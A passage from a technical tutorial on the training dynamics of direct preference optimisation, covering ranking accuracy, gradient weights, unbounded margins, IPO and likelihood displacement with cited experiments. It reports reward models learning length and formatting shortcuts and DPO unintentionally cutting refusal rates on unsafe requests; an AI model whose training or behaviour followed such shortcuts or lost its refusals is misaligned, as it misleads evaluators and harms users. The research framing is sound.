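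Chen and colleagues computed the idealised accuracy on AlpacaFarm, which has four votes per pair, for betas from 0.01 to 10. For Zephyr-7B-DPO, the per-token version had a median of 98% and a minimum of 86% across those betas, while the model's actual accuracy was 54%. The gap between actual accuracy and the median idealised accuracy, which they call the *alignment gap*, ranged from 19 to 59 points across the four models they examined.

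The 98% ideal accuracy is probably too high. The formula is defined for the probabilities of whole responses, but the per-token version uses length-normalised likelihoods. If two responses are each 100 tokens long, dividing both log-probabilities by 100 doesn't change which response is more likely, so it shouldn't change the ideal accuracy either. In the per-token formula, though, the division shrinks the reference model's gap by a factor of 100 and leaves the raters' term at full size, so the raters' preference overrides the model's too easily. The raw figures for Zephyr (42% against a median ideal of 99%) avoid that problem but are hard to reconcile with the stated settings. At a beta of 10, even a unanimous vote can shift the odds by a factor of only 2, which should overturn very few gaps of several nats, yet the lowest raw ideal in the range is 90%. The calculation also treats unanimity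 among four people as odds of about 1,000 to 1, which is far more than four votes can establish. At an ordinary beta of 0.1, where a unanimous vote outweighs a gap of up to 69 nats in the reference model, there probably is a large difference between actual and ideal accuracy, but its exact size is doubtful.

The paper's Theorem 4.1 explains why the loss can fall a long way without correcting a ranking, and it doesn't depend on any of those estimates. It states that the policy ranks a pair correctly if and only if

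$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} \leq -\log \sigma(\beta c)$$

To prove this, let $d = \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)$ be the chosen response's lead under the policy. The margin is $\beta$ times the change in that lead since the start of training. The lead started at $-c$, so the margin is $\beta(d + c)$ and the loss on the pair is $-\log \sigma(\beta(d+c))$. The loss decreases as $d$ rises, so the ranking is correct ($d \geq 0$) exactly when the loss is at most its value at $d = 0$, which is $-\log \sigma(\beta c)$.

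With $\beta = 0.1$, the thresholds are as follows.

| Rejected response's head start, $c$ (nats) | Loss at which the ranking becomes correct |
|---|---|
| −10 (chosen response already ahead) | 1.313 |
| 0 | 0.693 |
| 5 | 0.474 |
| 10 | 0.313 |
| 20 | 0.127 |
| 50 | 0.007 |

The kettle pair has a $c$ of 20, so its ranking flips only when its loss falls to 0.127, as calculated in the worked example. Its current loss of 0.313 would have been just low enough to flip the ranking if the head start were 10. A pair that the reference model already ranks correctly by 10 nats stays correct even if training raises its loss to 1.3. Head starts of tens of nats can easily arise with long responses, because a length difference of a few dozen tokens can produce one.

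Chen and colleagues then ran DPO on HH-RLHF with GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B, using three random seeds for each, and tracked 1,000 of the training pairs. In the Pythia run they describe in detail, fewer than 10% of the pairs that started with the wrong ranking had flipped to the correct ranking when validation loss reached its minimum, although the margins had been growing throughout. Ranking accuracy improved substantially only long after that point, when the model was overfitting. The hard pairs also had much longer responses than the easy ones, as expected from the theorem. These results come from one dataset and from models that are small and old by current standards, but the theorem applies to models of any size.

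Implicit-reward accuracy doesn't have this limitation. In a healthy DPO run, it can reach 0.70 while likelihood-ranking accuracy stays close to its starting value, so flat likelihood-ranking accuracy alone doesn't mean that training has stalled.

### Length and opening tokens

Chen and colleagues tested 14 models, from GPT-2 to Llama 2 Chat, on pairs of Reddit replies from the SHP dataset. By raw likelihood, all of them scored between 23.1% and 24.8%. Such different models are unlikely to score so similarly because they share the same preferences. More likely, the chosen replies are usually the longer ones, which raw likelihood penalises. Dividing the log-likelihood by length raises Zephyr-7B-DPO's accuracy from 23.4% to 42.5%.

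By the same numbers, always picking the reply to which GPT-2 assigns the lower probability would score about 76%, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that 48% of SHP's labels are random errors. A reward model that scores 75% on such data may have learned little beyond a preference for longer replies. Ranking the held-out pairs by token count alone takes seconds and gives a baseline that a trained model should beat.

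Formatting can work in the same way. Wang and colleagues point out that in RewardBench's mathematics pairs, chosen responses put the final answer in a LaTeX box while rejected ones put it after a heading, so a model can tell them apart without checking any mathematics.

Qi and colleagues studied how much of a response a reward model needs. They kept only the beginning of every chosen and rejected response, cutting each to the same fraction of its length, and trained new reward models on the shortened responses. The second column of the table gives average test accuracy on UltraFeedback. The other columns give accuracy on RewardBench after training on each of three datasets.

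| Share kept | UltraFeedback test | RewardBench, trained on Skywork | RewardBench, trained on UltraFeedback | RewardBench, trained on RLHFlow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 88.0% | 75.9% | 73.9% | 66.0% |
| 50% | 88.3% | 75.9% | 73.3% | 72.2% |
| 40% | 87.0% | 76.4% | 71.9% | 69.7% |
| 33% | – | 70.0% | 70.2% | 62.4% |
| 30% | 85.5% | – | – | – |
| 25% | – | 69.9% | 63.6% | 55.6% |
| 20% | 79.5% | – | – | – |
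| 10% | 70.5% | – | – | – |

Using half of each response worked as well as using the whole, and using a tenth still gave 70.5% accuracy on UltraFeedback. The results for DPO were similar. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had a length-corrected win rate of 21.5% before training, 24.9% after DPO on full Skywork responses and 25.2% after DPO on the first halves. With only a quarter of each response, the win rate was 21.1%, no better than before training.

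Part of this is unsurprising. When the question is whether 9.9 or 9.11 is larger, a good answer and a bad one differ in their first sentence, and the rest only elaborates. An opening can also reveal which model wrote a response or how polite it is, and the experiment can't separate these cues from substance. It doesn't remove length as a cue either, because each response lost the same fraction of its text and the longer one stayed longer.

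The RewardBench totals also hide some large shifts in individual categories. Cutting the Skywork responses in half lowered accuracy on chat from 81% to 73% and raised it on reasoning from 70% to 78%. Halving the RLHFlow responses raised reasoning accuracy from 60% to 84%, a suspiciously large gain that RewardBench's formatting cues may partly explain. Accuracy on UltraFeedback is steadier and declines gradually once less than half of the text remains. A new reward model that scores 0.70 on UltraFeedback has done no better than Qi and colleagues' small model did with the first tenth of each response.

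## Why accuracy stops moving while training continues

Noisy labels limit how high held-out accuracy can go, but they don't explain why accuracy on the training pairs also flattens, or why the loss and the margins usually keep changing after both accuracies level off. These patterns arise because the optimiser minimises the loss, which depends on both the sign and the size of each pair's margin, while accuracy depends only on the sign.

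### How hard each pair pushes

The loss on a pair with margin $m$ is $-\log\sigma(m)$. Since the slope of $\sigma$ at $m$ is $\sigma(m)(1-\sigma(m))$, the slope of the loss is

$$\frac{d}{dm}\big[-\log\sigma(m)\big] = -\big(1-\sigma(m)\big) = -\sigma(-m)$$

Gradient descent moves against the slope, so each pair pushes its own margin upwards with a strength of $\sigma(-m)$, its *gradient weight*. (The gradient with respect to the log-probabilities has an extra factor of beta, which is the same for every pair.)

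| Margin | Counts as | Gradient weight | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | wrong | 0.98 | 4.018 |
| 0 | tie | 0.50 | 0.693 |
| 1 | correct | 0.27 | 0.313 |
| 2 | correct | 0.12 | 0.127 |
| 5 | correct | 0.007 | 0.007 |

A pair's weight changes smoothly as its margin crosses zero, so a pair that has just become correct has about the same weight as when it was slightly wrong. The kettle pair from the worked example, with a margin of 1.0, is already correct but still has more than half of its initial weight. In a batch of 100 pairs, with 90 at a margin of 2 and 10 at −1, the correct pairs have a combined weight of 10.7 and the wrong ones 7.3. About 60% of the total weight therefore comes from pairs that can't raise accuracy any further.

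Accuracy changes only when a margin crosses zero. Early in a run all the margins are close to zero, so a small update can change the sign of many of them. Later they have spread out, and few are close enough to zero to change sign. If the margins follow a bell curve, accuracy depends only on the ratio of their mean to their standard deviation. A ratio of 0.67 gives an accuracy of 75%, and doubling every margin leaves accuracy at 75% because the ratio stays the same.

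In *On the Generalization of Preference Learning with DPO*, Im and Li (2024) describe the DPO loss as a smooth approximation to the ranking error, but the loss can still drive updates after the ranking error reaches zero. For one-token responses to prompts that fall into well-separated groups, they prove that DPO will, with high probability, rank every training pair correctly by a time when all the margins lie between 0.03 and 1.10. Training accuracy is then 100%, but every pair keeps at least half of its initial gradient weight, which starts at 0.5 and is still 0.25 at a margin of 1.10.

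In their equations, how much a pair's margin changes also depends on the gradient weights of other pairs. The effect of one pair on another depends on whether they share chosen and rejected tokens and on how similar the model's internal representations of the two prompts are. A pair with a weight of 0.007 does almost nothing to change its own margin, but that margin can still change a lot if related pairs have larger weights.

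### Four held-out pairs

Suppose that an invented held-out set has four pairs, measured at two checkpoints. By the later checkpoint, every margin has grown tenfold.

| Pair | Early margin | Early loss | Late margin | Late loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.598 | 2 | 0.127 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.554 | 3 | 0.049 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.644 | 1 | 0.313 |
| D | −0.4 | 0.913 | −4 | 4.018 |
| Average | 0.05 | 0.68 | 0.5 | 1.13 |

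Accuracy is 75% at both checkpoints. The average loss has risen from 0.68 to 1.13, well above the 0.693 of an untrained policy, even though the average margin has also risen, from 0.05 to 0.5.

Pair D accounts for the increase in loss. The loss on a correctly ranked pair can't fall below zero, so A, B and C together reduce the total by only 1.3. The loss on a wrongly ranked pair has no upper limit and grows by almost 1 for each further unit of margin in the wrong direction, so D alone adds 3.1. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability of D's label falls from 40% with the early policy to 2% with the late one. If all four margins grow in proportion, the average loss is lowest when they reach about 1.4 times their early size, so some growth in confidence would have been justified. Beyond that point, the policy is more confident than it should be when it ranks only three of the four pairs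 correctly.

Held-out loss can rise for a long time while held-out accuracy stays flat. It can even rise while accuracy improves, if one pair's margin rises from −0.1 to 0.1 while another's falls from −1 to −4. Both measurements are valid, because the loss also measures whether the policy's confidence matches how often it is right.

### Margins without a limit

The loss on a pair is positive at every finite margin and approaches zero only as the margin goes to infinity. If the model can rank all its training pairs correctly and then scale up the margins, each increase lowers the loss on every pair, so the loss never reaches a minimum. A network with billions of parameters can usually do both for a few thousand pairs.

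In *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, Fisch, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025) analyse a simple case in which no response appears in more than one pair and every response has its own free parameter. They prove that every policy that minimises the DPO loss in this case makes the chosen response infinitely more likely than the rejected one, at any beta. Beta can slow the approach to this limit but doesn't change the limit. No language model has a separate parameter for each response, but they argue that the case is closer to practice than it looks, since most datasets have only one or a few labels per pair.

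Growth without a limit need not be fast. Xu, Seyfioglu and Bouyarmane (2026), in *Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment*, solve for the margin of a single isolated pair when training proceeds in infinitesimally small steps:

$$e^{m} + m = \beta^2 t + C$$

Here $t$ is training time and $C$ depends on the starting margin. For large $t$, the margin grows like the logarithm of time. If the margin starts at zero, reaching 2 takes about 3 times as long as reaching 1, reaching 5 takes 56 times as long, and reaching 10 takes about 8,000 times as long.

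Real runs have a finite number of steps, so a pair effectively stops once its push is too small to matter. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026) represents this as a threshold $\kappa$ on the push including beta, $\beta\,\sigma(-m)$. Solving for the point at which the push falls to $\kappa$ gives the number of nats that the chosen response can gain on the rejected one:

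$$\frac{m}{\beta} = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\Big(\frac{\beta}{\kappa} - 1\Big)$$

With a threshold of 0.01, the gain is 7.8 nats at a beta of 0.5 and 22 nats at 0.1, and it peaks at 28 nats when beta is about 0.046. At a beta of 0.02 or less, the push starts out too weak to move the pair, which the paper calls a dead zone. These figures describe one idealised pair, and the paper warns against reading them as a training set's average margin. Adam, the usual optimiser, rescales gradients by their recent size, so a small beta probably matters less in practice than in the formula.

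### What a single label does to the KL constraint

*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) explains why the KL penalty in the objective behind DPO often doesn't stop the margins from growing.

If a share $\alpha$ of raters prefer one response to another, the ideal policy from the previous section raises the preferred response's log-probability relative to the rejected one's by $\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}$ nats. When 80% of raters prefer it, the increase is 13.9 nats at $\beta = 0.1$ and 2.8 nats at $\beta = 0.5$. When all raters prefer it, the increase is infinite at any $\beta$, and the ideal policy gives the rejected response zero probability.

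Few real preferences are unanimous, but a dataset can make them look that way. With the same 80% preference, which Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues use as their example, three raters would all pick the favourite about half the time ($0.8^3 = 0.51$). With a single rater, as in most preference datasets, the recorded vote is always unanimous. Nothing in the loss distinguishes a narrow preference from a universal one.

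They suggest that classic RLHF suffers less from this because developers regularise the reward model, which keeps the rewards finite. DPO drops the reward model and loses that protection. Having a reward model doesn't guarantee the protection, though. Hong, Tang and Wang (2026), in *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, describe ordinary reward models whose predicted preference probabilities converge to 1, and propose a loss that penalises moving away from a uniform prior. By their theorem, the best margin on a single pair is 0.69 with a penalty weight of 1 and 2.40 with a weight of 0.1.

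Conflicting labels can also stop DPO's margins from growing. Xu and colleagues show that if a share $e$ of the labels are flipped at random, the margin settles at $\log\frac{1-e}{e}$, which is 1.10 when a quarter are flipped. At that margin, the policy gives the true favourite a 75% chance of being preferred, which matches the share of correct labels. But this calculation averages over correct and flipped labels as if they applied to the same pair. If a model can memorise each label separately, the labels don't conflict, and its training margins can grow even on the mislabelled pairs.

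### Losses that stop pushing

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues attribute DPO's problem to how strongly its objective rewards certainty. In their framework, RLHF and DPO both maximise the log-odds of being preferred, minus a KL penalty. Raising the probability of being preferred from 98% to 99% adds about as much to the log-odds as raising it from 50% to 67%, and reaching certainty adds an infinite amount. Their alternative, identity preference optimisation (IPO), maximises the probability itself. Since a probability can't exceed 1, the KL penalty always has some effect.

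In practice IPO trains on pairs, as DPO does. Let $D$ be the number of nats that the chosen response has gained on the rejected one since the start of training, so that the DPO margin is $\beta D$. The IPO loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \Big(D - \frac{1}{2\tau}\Big)^2$$

where $\tau$ plays the role of beta. At a $\tau$ of 0.1 the target is a gain of 5 nats. Below the target the loss pushes the gain up, and above it the loss pulls the gain back down.

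SLiC (sequence likelihood calibration) uses a hinge loss, $\max(0, \delta - d)$, where $d$ is the chosen response's current lead in log-probability under the policy. The push is constant until the lead reaches $\delta$ and zero afterwards. A second term in the full SLiC loss keeps the policy close to what it learned in supervised training. The next table covers the case where the reference model gives both responses the same probability, so that $d = D$, with beta and $\tau$ set to 0.1 and $\delta$ to 15. The three columns have different scales, so only their signs can be compared.

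| Gain since the start (nats) | DPO gradient weight | IPO push | Hinge push |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | +10 | +1 |
| 5 | 0.38 | 0 | +1 |
| 10 | 0.27 | −10 | +1 |
| 20 | 0.12 | −30 | 0 |
| 50 | 0.007 | −90 | 0 |

In the kettle example, the careful answer has gained 10 nats. DPO would keep pushing it up, while IPO at these settings would bring the gain back to 5. The pair is correct by implicit reward in both cases, but the careful answer is still the less likely one because it started 20 nats behind. More training with IPO won't change that. Chen and colleagues prove that if the chosen response starts further behind than the target gain, a pair with zero IPO loss is still ranked incorrectly by likelihood. For IPO to rank the kettle pair correctly by likelihood, $\tau$ would have to be below 0.025.

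IPO's bound is also limited to the relative probabilities of the two responses. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that the loss controls only their ratio, so both probabilities can drift far from the reference model together without changing the loss.

### Margins in DPO and IPO runs

Xu and colleagues compared the DPO and IPO losses by training Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, on pairs of correct and incorrect solutions. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and freezes the original ones, and set both beta and $\tau$ to 0.1. For MATH, a set of competition problems, they trained on 11,600 examples for 3,000 steps of four pairs each, about one pass through the data. DPO finished with a margin of 465 and IPO with 0.4.

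| Dataset | Training examples | DPO | IPO | DPO, 10% of labels flipped | IPO, 10% of labels flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 11,600 | 465 | 0.4 | 44 | 1.4 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 7,000 | 257 | 8.5 | 41 | 7.1 |
| MBPP (programming) | 374 | 160 | 1.1 | 46 | 0.3 |
| AIME 2024 (olympiad qualifier) | 30 | 15 | −0.3 | 8.8 | −0.4 |

The paper defines its margin as $\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)$, the policy's lead in nats, whereas the margin in a training log is that lead minus the reference model's, multiplied by beta. If the reference model favoured neither response on average, TRL would report DPO's 465 as a margin of about 46. IPO's target of 5 applies to the increase in the lead since the start of training, so a final lead of 0.4 could mean that IPO stopped short or that the correct solutions started a few nats behind.

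The exact figures deserve little weight because they vary with the random seed. In a repeat with four seeds, DPO's margins at step 1,000 were 785, 2,219, 152 and 348, while IPO's were 4.9, 6.0, 4.9 and 7.1. The contrast between the methods is much more reliable, since even the lowest DPO margin is over 20 times the highest IPO margin. It also appeared in all seven models tested, with DPO's margins between 204 and 1,540 and IPO's between 0.5 and 7.2. IPO's measured margins mostly followed its target, at 45.9, 26.2, 8.0, 3.3 and 4.9 for targets of 50, 25, 10, 5 and 2.5 nats.

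The theory of an isolated pair can't account for the size of DPO's margins. At a logged margin of 46, a pair's gradient weight is about $10^{-20}$, and under the logarithmic formula, reaching that margin would take an impractically long run. Shared weights and Adam's rescaling presumably explain most of the discrepancy. A constant fitted to each scale of data absorbs such effects, and the fitted curve explains 85% of the variance in the main run. Margins in these runs grow far past the point where accuracy could register the change, though no finite run can show that they have no limit.

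Flipping 5% of the labels reduced DPO's final margin on 500 MATH problems from 1,041 nats to 114. Flipping 10% reduced it to 97, and flipping 20% reduced it to 64. The formula for conflicting labels predicts 29, 22 and 14 nats for these three runs. The measured margins are four to five times higher, but they fall in roughly the predicted proportions.

In one experiment, adjusting the loss changed the margin much more than the accuracy. Xu and colleagues added a term to the SimPO loss that treats each label as having a small chance $\varepsilon$ of being wrong. They trained an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on 60,000 UltraFeedback pairs with five values of $\varepsilon$. As $\varepsilon$ rose from 0.01 to 0.2, the final margin fell from 1,605 to 341, while the best accuracy stayed between 49% and 52%.

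Individual margins can also swing widely without affecting accuracy. One experiment tracked 50 training pairs from GSM8K under a variant of DPO that gives the rejected response's log-ratio a quarter of its usual weight. Margins rose above 100 nats and then fell back below that level 44 times, yet accuracy at the end was 100%. The proposed explanation is that once most pairs have large margins, the remaining hard pairs dominate the gradient, and fitting them can reduce the margins of the easy ones.

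### Telling three plateaus apart

A flat accuracy curve can mean that the model has fitted its training pairs, that it has learned all it can from noisy labels, or that it has learned very little. The first two often occur in the same run. For example, training accuracy may be near 1.00 while held-out accuracy stays at 0.72. The table shows the usual pattern for DPO and implicit-reward accuracy.

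| | Training pairs fitted | Held-out accuracy at its ceiling | Little learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training accuracy | near 1.00 | at or above held-out accuracy | near 0.50 |
| Held-out accuracy | usually lower | near the limit set by the labels | near 0.50 |
| Training loss | low and still falling | may still be falling | near 0.693 |
| Held-out loss | often rising | near its minimum, or rising after it | near 0.693 |
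| Average training margin | large and growing | clearly positive | near 0 |

Training accuracy near 1.00, which Zephyr also reached, is weak evidence of accuracy on new pairs. If a quarter of the labels are flipped at random, a training accuracy of 0.98 means that the model has memorised most of the wrong labels too. The gradient weights make this more likely late in a run, because a mislabelled pair at a margin of −4 has a weight of 0.98, about as much as eight correctly labelled pairs at a margin of 2 combined.

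It is harder to show that held-out accuracy has reached its ceiling, because an undertrained model can also level off at 0.72. One check is to compare accuracy at different margins. Under Bradley-Terry, the policy should agree with the label on 73% of held-out pairs where its margin is about 1 in either direction, and on 88% where it is about 2. If accuracy is no higher at the larger margins, training has made the model more confident without making it better at predicting preferences. Another check is to have new raters label the held-out pairs that the model gets wrong. If the original labels were the problem, the new raters will agree with the model on most of these pairs, or about three-quarters of them if the model is perfect and raters have a 25% error rate. If they mostly confirm the original labels, the model still has something to learn.

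When accuracy stays near 0.50, the loss and margins show whether the policy has changed. In *Learning from Saturated Data* (2026), a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model judged its own answers to GSM8K problems and trained on the resulting pairs with DPO. Its margin stayed near zero throughout, whereas training on pairs labelled by a 30-billion-parameter judge raised it steadily. The paper attributes this to poor agreement between the two judges, whose rankings of answers to the same question had an average correlation of −0.20. Disagreement can't be the whole explanation, because a model can learn bad labels if they are consistent. The small model's judgements probably had too little consistent pattern for DPO to learn.

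Accuracy may also stop rising because the learning rate is too low or the data mixes many kinds of preference. Im and Li fine-tuned Llama-2-7B to answer as one or more personas would, and found that margins grew more slowly as the number of personas rose from 1 to 16. Training repeatedly on a few dozen pairs helps show whether the problem is the optimiser settings or the labels. If the model can't fit those pairs, the settings are at fault. If it fits them easily but its accuracy stays near 0.50 on held-out pairs, the labels probably contain little that generalises, or the model needs more data to learn it.

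Held-out accuracy can also be 0.50 when the loss is far above 0.693. For example, if half the margins are 2 and the other half are −2, the average loss is 1.13. In that case, the policy has changed a great deal and acquired strong preferences unrelated to the held-out labels.

None of this applies to likelihood-ranking accuracy, which counts a pair as correct when the policy gives the better response the higher log-probability. Xu and colleagues trained two models on UltraFeedback with DPO, using five seeds each, and reported best accuracies of 49.0% and 48.0%, with no variation between seeds. They attributed the lack of variation to saturation. Elsewhere in the paper, though, they use likelihood-ranking accuracy. If they also used it here, the reference model's ranking could have determined the result.

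## What can change in the model while the ranking stays the same

The margin, the DPO loss and preference accuracy depend only on the difference between the two responses' scores, so they do not change when both scores shift by the same amount. The policy can make both responses 10 or even 1,000 times less likely, and all three stay the same. Because the probabilities of all possible responses add up to one, the probability these two lose goes to other responses, most of which appear in no preference pair.

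### Three possible responses

Suppose the kettle question had only three possible answers: the careful one (chosen), the hasty one (rejected), and one that recommends bleach and doesn't appear in any preference pair. The table shows invented probabilities for a reference model and two policies, with beta set to 0.1.

| | Reference | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful answer (chosen) | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.04 |
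| Hasty answer (rejected) | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| Bleach answer (in no pair) | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.95 |
| Implicit reward, chosen | 0 | 0.041 | −0.230 |
| Implicit reward, rejected | 0 | −0.098 | −0.369 |
| Margin | 0 | 0.139 | 0.139 |
| DPO loss | 0.693 | 0.626 | 0.626 |

Policy B recommends bleach 95% of the time, even though both policies make the careful answer four times as likely as the hasty one. The two policies have the same margin and the same loss, and both rank the pair correctly by implicit reward and by likelihood.

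The RLHF objective would distinguish policy A from policy B. It penalizes KL divergence from the reference model, which is 0.15 nats for policy A and 1.35 nats for policy B. A reward model would also score the bleach answer, because policy B would keep producing it. DPO starts from the same objective, but its loss evaluates only the two responses in each pair.

Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) show in a lemma in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* that any policy that minimises the DPO loss can be turned into another minimiser. This is done by multiplying the probabilities of all the responses in the data for a prompt by one common factor and distributing the remaining probability over the other responses in any way. The optimal RLHF policy $\pi^*$ is therefore one of many minimisers.

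In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) reach the same conclusion by counting unknowns. They write each preference pair as a vector with one entry for every possible prompt and response. The entry is +1 for the chosen response, −1 for the rejected one and 0 elsewhere. The policy's log-ratios to the reference model form another vector of the same length, and the loss depends on that vector only through its dot product with each pair's vector. A dataset might have 60,000 pairs, but there are far more possible responses, so the policy can change in many ways that leave every dot product the same.

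Their smallest example has two conflicting labels, one preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ and the other the reverse, plus a third response that appears in no comparison. If the reference model gives $y_1$ and $y_2$ equal probability, the loss is at its minimum whenever the policy does too. Probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 satisfy this, and so do 0.001, 0.001 and 0.998. The conflict is there only to give the loss a minimum at a finite margin. With a single consistent label, the margin would grow without limit, as the previous section explained, but probability could still shift to the third response without changing the loss.

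Training may not end up at policy B. If every response had its own adjustable score, each DPO step would raise the chosen response's score and lower the rejected one's by the same amount, and the chosen response's probability would always go up. Kim and colleagues saw roughly this when they took one training step on one pair. The chosen response became more likely, the rejected one became less likely, and the probabilities of unrelated responses barely changed. But a response similar in meaning to the chosen one also became more likely, because a language model uses the same weights for all its responses. When they took a step on many pairs at once, many of the chosen responses became less likely.

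Rafailov and colleagues got a similar result in a toy problem with a small recurrent network that picks one of three actions at each step. They trained it on the preferred sequence of a single pair, then applied DPO, IPO or SLiC to that pair. The probability of both sequences fell under all three losses, and a substantial share of the probability went to sequences outside the pair.

### Likelihood displacement

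Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this pattern *likelihood displacement*. By their definition, it occurs when training lowers both the loss and the average log-probability of the chosen responses. The definition also applies to single pairs, and the kettle pair in the first section's worked example meets it. Some later work uses the term for a more drastic effect, DPO's tendency to take the probabilities of both responses to zero (*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, 2026).

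Displacement is benign if the responses that gain probability are as good as the chosen one, for example because they paraphrase it. Razin and colleagues call it catastrophic when probability shifts to substantially worse responses.

They looked for the harmful kind in the simplest setting they could construct. Each prompt contained a statement, and the model answered with a single token whether it agreed. After supervised training on the preferred tokens, they ran DPO on one prompt at a time. The table shows the preferred token's probability at the start and at its lowest point, averaged over ten prompts.

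| Model | Chosen | Rejected | Probability of chosen | Tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes | No | 0.96 → 0.27 | other spellings of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | "Yes", another spelling of "no" |
| Gemma-2B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.77 | other spellings of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | other spellings of "no", "yes", "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.03 | other spellings of "yes" |
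| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | other spellings of "sure", "Maybe", "No", "Never" |

When the two tokens were opposites, displacement was harmless, even when it was as large as Llama's fall from 0.99 to 0.03, because the probability moved to versions of the preferred word with different capitalization or a leading space. When the tokens meant nearly the same thing, words with the opposite meaning also gained probability. For example, a model trained to prefer "No" to "Never" became more likely to say "Yes". The effect also appeared without the supervised round and with IPO instead of DPO.

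This follows from how a language model computes token probabilities. The network turns the text so far into a vector, the *hidden state*. Every token also has a vector, its *unembedding*, and the token's score (its *logit*) is the inner product of the two. The quickest way to raise the score of "No" relative to "Never" is to move the hidden state along the difference between their unembeddings. That difference leaves out whatever the two words have in common, which here is most of their meaning.

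In a two-dimensional example with invented numbers, the first coordinate stands for how negative a word is and the second for how emphatic it is. The vector for "No" minus the vector for "Never" is (−0.2, −1). Training moves the hidden state by five times this difference, while the word vectors stay fixed.

| Word | Vector | Change in logit | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
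| No (chosen) | (1, 0) | −1.0 | 0.90 | 0.71 |
| Never (rejected) | (1.2, 1) | −6.2 | 0.05 | below 0.001 |
| Yes | (−1, 0) | +1.0 | 0.05 | 0.29 |

The loss measures only the lead of "No" over "Never", which has grown by 5.2 nats. But "Never" was slightly more negative than "No", so moving the model away from "Never" also moved it away from negation, and "Yes" is now almost six times as likely as before.

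For responses of many tokens, the hidden states along the two texts matter as well. Razin and colleagues derive a similarity measure from this, the *centred hidden embedding similarity* (CHES). With $H_w$ for the sum of the hidden states along the chosen response and $H_l$ for the sum along the rejected one, it is

$$\text{CHES} = \langle H_w, H_l \rangle - \lVert H_w \rVert^2$$

The higher the score, the more similarly the model represents the two responses, and the worse displacement should be. Researchers tested this prediction by sorting UltraFeedback by score, taking five subsets of 512 pairs from the lowest to the highest scores, and running DPO on each separately. Displacement worsened from each subset to the next. Chosen responses became more likely after training on the lowest-scoring pairs and much less likely after training on the highest-scoring ones. The number of edits needed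 to turn one response into the other, which earlier work had proposed as a warning sign, was not a useful predictor of displacement. In high-scoring pairs, the rejected response was often longer than the chosen one, because nearly all inner products between hidden states are positive and a longer rejected response adds more of them to the score.

Displacement made two models refuse fewer unsafe requests in an experiment meant to make them refuse more. Razin and colleagues started with Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already refused most unsafe requests. Each model wrote two responses to every unsafe prompt in a benchmark called SORRY-Bench, and a judge model classified each response as a refusal or a non-refusal. When a pair contained one of each, the refusal was labelled as chosen. For over 70% of the prompts both responses were refusals, so a reward model picked the better one.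 DPO on these pairs reduced the loss as expected, but it also lowered the refusal rate on the training prompts from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama, with similar drops on test prompts.

The evidence that similar pairs caused the drop is fairly strong. When Razin and colleagues trained only on the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-corrected CHES scores, the drop disappeared. DPO on a separate set of human-labelled responses from many different models also raised the probability of the chosen responses and left the refusals intact. The setting does favour the effect, since a model that already refuses most requests will produce many pairs of near-identical refusals. Razin and colleagues suppose that displacement is often benign in general instruction training, where DPO has a good record. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) still treats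 displacement as a critical problem and cites similar pairs as its likely source.

### When a fall in chosen probability is expected

A falling chosen log-probability looks alarming in a log, but Rafailov and colleagues give a reason to expect it. Developers usually train the reference model on the chosen responses before DPO begins, so those responses resemble samples from the reference model. The average of $\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ over the reference model's own samples is minus a KL divergence:

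$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big] = -D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta\big)$$

The average therefore starts at zero and becomes negative as soon as the policy moves away from the reference model, which happens whenever the policy learns something.

Rafailov and colleagues checked whether output gets worse as the chosen responses become less likely. On a Reddit summarisation task, they plotted the win rate, as judged by GPT-4, against the square root of the fall in the chosen responses' average implicit reward. Win rates rose at first as likelihood fell, and declined only past a certain point. The researchers even call some of this displacement necessary for improvement under the standard procedure.

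The size of a fall in log-probability can also mislead, because a long response adds up small changes over many tokens. The careful kettle answer lost 5 nats over 150 tokens, which makes each token about 3% less likely on average. The policy was already very unlikely to generate that exact text, and it may have shifted some of the lost probability to paraphrases.

This reply concerns an average, so it doesn't justify a fall in the chosen response's probability for any particular pair. It also assumes that the chosen responses resemble the reference model's own output. If they came from a stronger model and the reference model wasn't trained on them first, their probability could rise, so a fall would need another explanation. The argument also doesn't establish which responses gain the lost probability, so Policy B from the bleach example is consistent with it too.

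### The squeezing effect

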